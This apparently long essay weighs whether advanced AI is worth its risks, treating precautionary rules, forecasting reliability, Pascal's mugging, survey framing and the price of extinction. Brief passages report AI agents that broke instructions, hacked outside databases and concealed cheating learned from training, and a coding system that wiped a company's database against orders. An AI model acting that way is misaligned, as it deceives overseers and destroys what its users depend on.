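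Caution about unknown dangers therefore requires judging which option is likely to bring worse surprises. People have always lived without superintelligence, which is some reason to expect worse surprises from building it. This is only moderate evidence, because a future without superintelligence would also be unfamiliar, with more powerful biotechnology and weapons.

### Repeated bets and ruin

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet everything she has on a game she wins 60% of the time. If she wins, her money doubles, and if she loses, she has nothing left. Every bet increases her expected wealth by 20%, so after ten bets it is more than six times what she started with. But the chance that she has any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because she has 1,024 times her original stake in the rare case that she wins all ten bets.

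If a new technology endangers everyone at once, humanity cannot risk only part of what it has, as a sensible gambler would, or win back its losses later. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, therefore want a stricter rule for global harms than for local ones. Under their rule, nobody should take an action suspected of being able to cause severe worldwide harm unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and those who propose the action must provide the evidence. NECSI's *Precautionary Principle* justifies this by treating ruin as infinitely harmful, so that even large and very likely benefits cannot outweigh a small chance of it.

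The gambler's story shows why people should not repeatedly accept the same chance of ruin, and Häggström made the same argument about releases of new AI models. The story does not show that people should refuse every chance of ruin. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 4% however many releases there were. A company that accepts some risk now has to explain why the risk will fall with later releases, which is hard to do when the models are becoming more powerful.

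Treating ruin as an infinite loss also goes too far. The expected loss from release is then infinite at any probability of ruin above zero, but so is the expected loss from holding back if that leaves even the slightest chance of extinction from something else. Comparing the two can't show which option is better. A very large finite loss, such as the 1,000,000 in the table, still gives ruin far more weight than ordinary losses and allows people to choose the smaller risk.

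The demand for near-certainty also has a mixed record. Taleb and colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops, and Gardiner did the same with his. Sunstein remarks that this example now looks badly out of date, and that strict rules on the crops might have deprived very poor people of cheap nutrition. Taleb and colleagues reply that the absence of observed harm does not rule out hidden risks. That will still be true in a century, so they need to say what evidence would be enough.

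### Waiting to learn

Holding back a system need not be permanent. Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being deadly, with the payoffs in the table. Releasing it now has an expected value of about −990, and never releasing it has a value of 0. If waiting a year reduced the benefit from 10 to 9 but allowed researchers to test the system perfectly, waiting would have an expected value of 0.999 × 9, or about 9.

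The value of waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a faulty system after a loss of only 100, releasing it now would be worth about 9.9, and the year's delay would be a mistake. It also depends on the test being very good. A test that missed one deadly system in ten would leave an expected loss of 100, far more than the benefit of 9. In this example, the test would have to catch more than 99% of deadly systems for waiting to be better than giving up the system altogether.

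In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the same problem for a whole economy. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come.

In their numerical example, there is at first a 20% chance that a disaster is on its way, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. After t years without a disaster, the odds that one is still coming have fallen to

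0.25 × e^(−0.05t)

which means a probability of 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain is larger than

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with it)

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at one half, and let the damage range from one to five times the technology's output, depending on the sector.

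If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower full adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage, so the sectors where the most can go wrong should wait longer. But the least harmful sectors should start using the technology sooner when it improves faster, after about 9 years instead of 18 by their formula.

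Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxing its use, or barring it from the sectors where it could do the most harm until people know it is relatively safe. For AI, that might mean allowing meal planners long before laboratory assistants that can design viruses. Restricting AI by sector is less reassuring if the same model does both jobs.

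Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can learn only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, and it may be better to experiment in a few sectors. Bostrom's timing model likewise gives no reason to wait when safety research is making no progress. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also fits extinction poorly, because it assumes that the economy survives the disaster and can respond to it. And a decade without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if the dangerous systems do not yet exist.

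Waiting for evidence can even favour the technology, because companies can go on releasing AI while regulators defer a decision. US government guidance in force until 2023 allowed regulators to defer a decision while they gathered more data, with a warning that delay has costs. Someone who says "wait until we know more" might want to delay either the systems or the rules, and only delaying the systems protects against irreversible harm.

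### Estimating the danger anyway

Some researchers are trying to reduce the uncertainty rather than find the best rule for making decisions under it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that missing probabilities are only part of the problem with AI, because nobody can list all the harms whose probabilities would need estimating. Analysts also tend to infer future disasters only from past ones.

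Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write equally detailed scenarios for AI and a separate group of underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process would gradually identify disasters that no one had imagined before. It could also restrain pessimists, since a frightening story may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

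The underwriters would still have no track record to work from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" ones. Nuclear engineers can break a possible meltdown into smaller failures and estimate the chance of each. This requires a reasonably complete list of what can go wrong, which nobody has for an AI system that can take on almost any task.

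Other work seeks policies that do not depend on a good estimate of the risk. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not rely on any single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. It recommends several layers of protection, stricter controls for riskier uses, and regular revision. This approach suits harms that grow gradually, but revising the rules would not help after human extinction.

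Better estimates would change the verdict in the table only if they greatly lowered the top of the probability range. Minimax regret would favour release only if it fell from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 53,000, and worst-case expected value only if it fell below 1 in 100,000. Scenarios and expert judgement are unlikely to justify such low limits for a new kind of system.

Touzet and colleagues examined five other dangerous industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the outcomes they consider unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees because they understand too little of how their models work. Touzet and colleagues call for urgent research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

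## The view that speculative harms deserve little weight

People who agree that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is can still draw opposite conclusions. Gardiner treats that ignorance as a reason to avoid the worst outcome. A sceptic can answer that nobody has a good estimate for an alien invasion either, and that governments sensibly spend nothing on preventing one.

Sceptics give speculative harms little weight for three reasons. Some argue that no evidence supports the published probabilities of catastrophe. Others accept that the probability is above zero but deny that a tiny chance should decide everything just because the stakes are enormous. The third argument is that worrying about a remote disaster distracts from harms that AI is already causing. People often treat these as a single argument, although someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

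### Where a probability could come from

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, and they think people should ask the same about AI. They know of only three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic, and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

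Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they start from similar past events. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of comparable drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for selling insurance. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

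A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen, even though nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but this assumption is shaky and doesn't help predict whether people could control the machine.

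The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no special evidence or models behind it.

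AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* does not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but it opposes governments using probability estimates of existential risk to restrict what people may do. It argues that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The essay was republished under this title in 2026, and the new version says that newer estimates are no more rigorous. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is also skeptical of the figures, comparing them to late-night talk in a college dormitory, but it warns readers against dismissing the danger just because they distrust the people describing it.

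This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. The comparison with aliens is less fair, because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop more powerful AI.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it is difficult to use past performance to decide which forecasters to trust about rare events. In it, two forecasters both know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Such events come up so seldom, and the error affects the score so little, that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

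The result depends on how small the exaggerated figure is. By the same formula, if a forecaster never went below 10%, the exaggeration would become noticeable after about 10,000 forecasts under the first rule. So a good record cannot rule out that a forecaster inflates minute risks to 1%, but it is better evidence that they don't inflate them to 10%. Even then, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

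*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades studying forecasters. The project uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI causing losses that range from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can compare the forecasts of smaller losses with what happens, and use the results to judge the forecasts of larger ones. So far the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The method will help less if humanity doesn't survive the first serious accident, because there will have been no smaller losses to learn from.

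### An unreliable estimate is not an estimate of zero

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should trust the 10% figure, the true risk could still be 10%, or higher, or far lower. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) describes a safety rule that he thinks applies everywhere from aviation to zoo-keeping: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, ignoring extinction would require good evidence that it is extremely unlikely, which nobody can provide if there is no sound method for estimating the risk.

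It is also hard to reach a very low number while admitting the possibility of a mistake. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that the arguments for catastrophe fail completely, but thinks there would be a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade if they were sound. The sceptic's overall probability is then

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5%. Spread evenly over the decade, this is about nine times the yearly break-even figure of 1 in 18,600 for everyday goods. To get below that figure, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.4% sure that the arguments fail. These inputs are guesses too, but they show how much confidence it takes to leave the risk out.

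Narayanan and Kapoor see reasons to expect published estimates of extinction risk to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range. This is fair criticism of the estimates, but the penalty is so heavy because a forecaster who assigns zero claims to be certain the event won't happen.

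They advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and not to restrict AI development. They add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and governments should also want policies that work if the danger is large.

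Another reader pointed out that even an accurate probability is a poor guide to policy by itself, because officials need to know how much a policy would change it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody tries to deflect it. It is much harder to say how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe, because companies already work on controlling their products in order to sell them.

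Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom, while Häggström puts it on developers. People will treat missing evidence as permission to build or as a reason to wait depending on whether they start from freedom or from safety, and better forecasting might not change their minds.

### Speculative benefits

People can doubt that AI is likely to cause extinction and still think it is important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations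 can change than on how fast the technology improves.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are testing how close that is. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want several kinds of defence. One is making models behave as intended, but they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Better preparation for pandemics would save lives whether or not AI was involved in the outbreak. It would help much less against an AI that had taken control of the governments and companies responsible for it.

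Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the more spectacular predicted benefits, such as superintelligence rapidly curing nearly all diseases. AI may speed up drug discovery without shortening clinical trials much, and these take years. They want to study how to make testing faster rather than assume that a sufficiently clever machine will get round the problem.

That is a consistent position. Nobody has a reference class for Bostrom's 1,400-year lives or a theory from which to deduce them, so a sceptic who leaves extinction out of the calculation for lack of evidence has to leave them out too. Modest medical progress can stay in, because medicine has a long record of it. The sceptic then weighs that progress and the everyday goods, worth about $538 a year to the average American, against the harms already observed from AI.

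### Pascal's mugging

Some sceptics accept that the probability is above zero and object to what happens when somebody multiplies it by a huge number. Their favourite illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a wonderful reward tomorrow. Pascal does not believe him. But suppose he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value of the offer is

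10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

happy days, which is surely worth more than a wallet. If Pascal is more suspicious than that, the mugger can simply name a larger reward.

If Pascal found every tenfold increase in the promised reward at least ten times harder to believe, the mugger could not raise the offer's expected value by promising more, and Pascal could keep his wallet. He could also put a ceiling on utility, as Jones does for consumption, so that no reward could make up for a sufficiently small probability.

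Some arguments about extinction resemble the mugger's. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths, at a risk of one in a million, counts only people alive now. Including 10¹⁶ possible future people raises the figure to 10 billion at the same risk. Bostrom has made still larger estimates of the number of future people by assuming that they will settle other galaxies or live as computer programs. Some of these estimates give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War. Someone who took these calculations literally would therefore avoid even ordinary activities such as crossing a street.

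This is why he gives the 8,000 expected deaths "very serious weight" but does not base his argument on them. He also declines to say how large a benefit would justify a risk that small.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest way to deal with the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on any given day, a risk such men usually ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the same approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), with a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count for nothing under Buffon's threshold but in full under Monton's.

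A threshold also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. If it were one in a million, a technology with a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing one person would count as slightly dangerous, while one with a 0.99-in-a-million chance of killing everybody would count as perfectly safe.

It is also hard to decide which probabilities to compare with the threshold. A 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe is well above a threshold of one in a million, but an analyst could divide it into 10,000 detailed scenarios that each fall below that threshold. Petra Kosonen examines several ways of ignoring small probabilities in her thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). One avoids this problem by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small slice of probability at each end, so the result does not depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Kosonen nevertheless argues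 that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way of handling tiny chances of enormous value has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years, again multiplying the probability by 0.999, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile. But after 50,000 of them, the person has only about a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die at once.

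Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it approves of giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. A theory that stops the exchanges is timid, because at some point it turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to approve of every exchange but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, and the dying person, much like Norcross's trolley driver, could then always find a better choice than the previous one.

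A sceptic can defend ignoring a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but this is the timid position, and it has a drawback. Expected value reasoning leads to absurd results in extreme cases, but that does not show that ignoring small risks avoids absurd results.

### Whether the risk is tiny

None of this applies to a risk of 1% or 10%. The passengers at the opening bridge haven't fallen for a mugging when they refuse to jump at a 1% risk. At the 10% that Hubinger and Hinton have mentioned, we can decide without appealing to infinite values, future generations or extremely large numbers.

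Much lower estimates are also too high to make this a case of Pascal's mugging. The general forecasters' median of 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone that. Even that figure, around 0.015%, would mean 1.2 million expected deaths, and it is well above the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger's claim.

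Narayanan and Kapoor compare some concern about AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They mean the concern of people who give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent so many future lives. For catastrophes that would kill billions of living people, they accept that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications for policy, but they object that nobody has justified the 1% figure.

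The comparison with a mugging therefore works only if one has already replaced the published estimates with a tiny probability. Showing that the estimates are unreliable justifies rejecting them, but it does not establish that the probability is tiny.

### Harms that are already here

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics soon replied that such warnings were a distraction. Lajoie and Sridhar made this argument that year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. *AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 paper by Nancy Jecker and colleagues, opens with a Buddhist tale about a hare who is hit by a falling fruit, decides that the world is ending and starts a stampede. Jecker and her colleagues worry that talk of existential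 risk draws attention away from other ethical problems with AI.

The argument has since changed, because some sceptics now also worry about large disasters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) accepts that people could do terrible damage with AI and complains that the focus on extinction hides this. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few working warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, so a study of extinction threats can leave out a disaster of that size.

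AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* points out that few people outside the field noticed when swarms of AI agents carried out hacks in the summer of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September and warned of human extinction, got far more attention. Narayanan and Kapoor think that Coxon and others like him are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings are bad for AI safety.

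The contrast shows that extinction makes a better headline than hacking, but not that the hacks would have received more coverage if Coxon had kept quiet. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give other explanations: hacks are in the news every day, this one did no known harm to ordinary people, and only about half a percent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important issue.

Their best example of neglect, pandemic preparation, also began well before the present alarm about AI. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation, and governments never carried out most of the advice. A 2019 report estimated that it would cost most countries just $1 to $2 per person per year. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians more for disaster relief than for prevention. They also credit effective altruists, members of a movement that tries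 to do the most good with limited resources, with championing the cause. Many people in that movement also worry about extinction from AI, so the same people can evidently hold both concerns.

Harford also worries that the most dangerous risks are the ones people forget while they worry about something else. The AI forecasters he describes put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. They put the chance from AI at less than 5%, so other causes must account for at least 3.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to spend money on other dangers as well, but it doesn't affect how much weight a company should give to extinction when deciding whether to release a model, because the harm would be just as bad however much press coverage it had received.

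### Gowers and the layers of argument

Until recently Gowers worried about climate change and hardly at all about extinction by AI. In October 2026 he described how he had begun to change his mind. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about the AI risk than about the climate. He also admitted avoiding the subject. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he would find it hard to look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He compared this to refusing, years earlier, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it turned him into a vegetarian.

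Gowers thinks a debate like this one has layers. The bottom layer contains people's first objections to an issue, the next contains the standard replies, and the third contains answers to those replies. In a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer.

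An essay in Breakthrough Journal that is otherwise sceptical of talk about extinction offers a reply to that objection. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The essay finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. If that is right, an AI could do serious damage without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. Such damage is still far short of killing everyone, and a sceptic can reply that better training and containment would prevent it.

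Gowers later read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, within 24 hours, and thought it better than he had expected. He has joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman announced the institute in September 2026, after winning a Fields Medal and deciding to leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers says he joined because the stakes are high and he does not know how worried he should be. He is too uncertain to recommend a particular view of the risk, but he wants people who dismiss it for bottom-layer reasons to learn the replies and look for answers to them.

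## What counts as a bad outcome, and compared with what

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate was about AI killing every human. A day later, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, agreed with Jacob Coxon's similar warning. But Christiano's own words were "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and he added that most people could die. Neither outcome has to mean extinction, since some people could survive, and humans could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying.

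People who argue about whether AI is worth the risk often have different outcomes in mind and measure them against different baselines, and a percentage doesn't show either difference.

### From 50 deaths to eight billion

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as putting the odds of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the same figure among estimates of extinction risk, while acknowledging that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. A war that set civilisation back a century would presumably count under Amodei's wording, but it would not be extinction.

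Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote about "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the phrase grimly funny and asks what could be as bad as extinction. The usual answer is permanent disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines this as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and compares it to what humans have done to chimpanzees. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes a milder version, in which people gradually hand decisions to machines until they no longer understand their own situation, and a stranger one, in which AIs keep humans as pets.

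Some people would find a comfortable but disempowered life, like a pet's, almost as bad as death, and others would hardly mind. Anyone who multiplies the probability of "extinction or disempowerment" by the badness of extinction is treating the two outcomes as equally bad, which is close to the first group's view.

Official definitions differ too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare two from long international consultations. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". Loss of control has arguably already happened under the European definition, since a coding system once wiped a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing. It has not happened under the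 report's definition, because people easily regained control.

Laws set much lower thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Extinction would kill 160 million times that many people. Stix and colleagues use a similar sum, about $1.4 billion, to separate minor failures from serious ones. They looked for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe but did not find one.

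Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic uses the same thresholds as California, and concludes that Anthropic thinks a model "should be permitted" to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. This confuses a threshold for blocking a model with permission to do harm. A company whose product killed 40 people could still face lawsuits and prosecution, unless the bill also ruled those out. The low threshold does have an odd effect on public debate, though, because "catastrophic risk" can now refer to a bad industrial accident in a compliance document and to human extinction in a resignation letter.

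### How the question changes the answer

The best-known figure for AI risk comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those whom Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted. Each researcher saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A separate question asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence would be if someone builds it.

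| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

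Inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could also cause it using an AI that obeyed them perfectly. So the second row should not be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same medians for these two questions, which makes a fluke less likely. People probably find a disaster easier to believe when the question mentions how it might happen. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can double a median. The mean is only about three percentage points higher in the second row.

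News reports then changed the meaning again. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise describes the mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk". Nobody asked the researchers to split their figure between extinction and disempowerment, so the probability of extinction alone cannot be recovered.

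AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the 5% median did not come from worried researchers being more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and researchers who had given little or no thought to the subject also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence against that kind of bias, but it does not show that 5% means anything precise to someone who has barely considered the question.

The format of the answer has a much larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 study in which the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. For existential risk from AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*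 says that college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between formats. AI researchers' answers may depend less on the format, because they are used to numbers and because those who had thought more about the risk gave higher figures. But a gap that large could move a risk from far above the break-even probability for everyday goods to far below it.

Newer surveys are hard to compare with the 2023 one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the first question. The audience had chosen to come, the question added the condition "unimpeded", people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced since the earlier survey, any of which could explain part of the difference. *Large language models put existential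 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the original question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers are weak evidence about the danger because the models learned from human writing, quite possibly including news about the survey.

Individual estimates also come with different deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date in the cited interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three would be meaningless. Williams's figure is especially easy to misuse because it applies only if nobody acts on warnings like his.

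### The price of extinction

People who agree on what extinction means still value it very differently. Stix and colleagues needed a dollar figure to plot disasters of different sizes on one graph, so they valued extinction at $543.5 trillion. This is the average of $600 trillion, which the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner calculated in 2004 by valuing a life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world.

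US agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, so eight billion deaths would cost $80,000 trillion. That is 147 times the figure on the graph and 133 times Posner's.

| Method | Price of extinction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487 trillion | The people themselves, and everything they would have earned or enjoyed |
| Posner, $50,000 a life | $600 trillion | Most of what people in rich countries would pay to avoid small risks of death |
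| $10 million a life | $80,000 trillion | Future generations, and any extra badness in everyone dying together |

Counting only wealth gives a strange result, because the deaths of the poorest billion people, who own almost nothing, would barely change the total. Posner does count people, and his $600 trillion is 12 billion lives at $50,000 each. Twelve billion is about 50% more people than are alive now, so his total is low only because he values each life at so little.

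The highest figure also has problems. It is 164 times the world's wealth, so nobody could pay it. That does not make it wrong, but it does mean using a method beyond the small risks it was meant for. The figure also applies an American rate to everyone. People in poor countries would pay much less for safety because they have less money, so using their own rates would reduce the total. But it would also treat their deaths as less important, which few people would defend when the question is whether to risk killing them.

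The choice of loss figure matters little for Stix and colleagues, because their graph has a logarithmic scale, on which multiplying a loss by 147 moves it by about 15 points out of 100. But it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the figure to make a decision. If AI's everyday benefits are worth $183 billion a year, the break-even probability is about 1 in 440,000 a year when the loss is valued at $80,000 trillion, and 1 in 3,000 when it is valued at $543.5 trillion. Using the smaller figure therefore makes the same AI look almost 150 times safer to build.

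The lower price for extinction seems much too low when compared with lesser disasters. In one scenario in the same paper, people shut down an automated economy that has escaped their control and endure decades of hardship as a result. Stix and colleagues price this at $16.7 trillion, based on the Great Depression. At the lower price, extinction would be only about 33 times as bad as a long depression. They also give the full price of extinction to Dung's scenario of permanent disempowerment, because Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form. That price would be hard to justify for a future in which everyone lives comfortably under the rule of machines, since nobody would have died.

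### Harm or missed benefit

A baseline is the situation we compare an outcome with to judge whether it is a gain or a loss. A cure for cancer that never arrives is a missed benefit compared with the world as it is, but a harm compared with the world that AI could bring about. On the second comparison, whoever delayed AI may seem responsible for the deaths the cure would have prevented.

Descriptions of this kind affect what people choose. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment in which people imagined that a disease was about to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 people chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance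 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, and 78% took the gamble.

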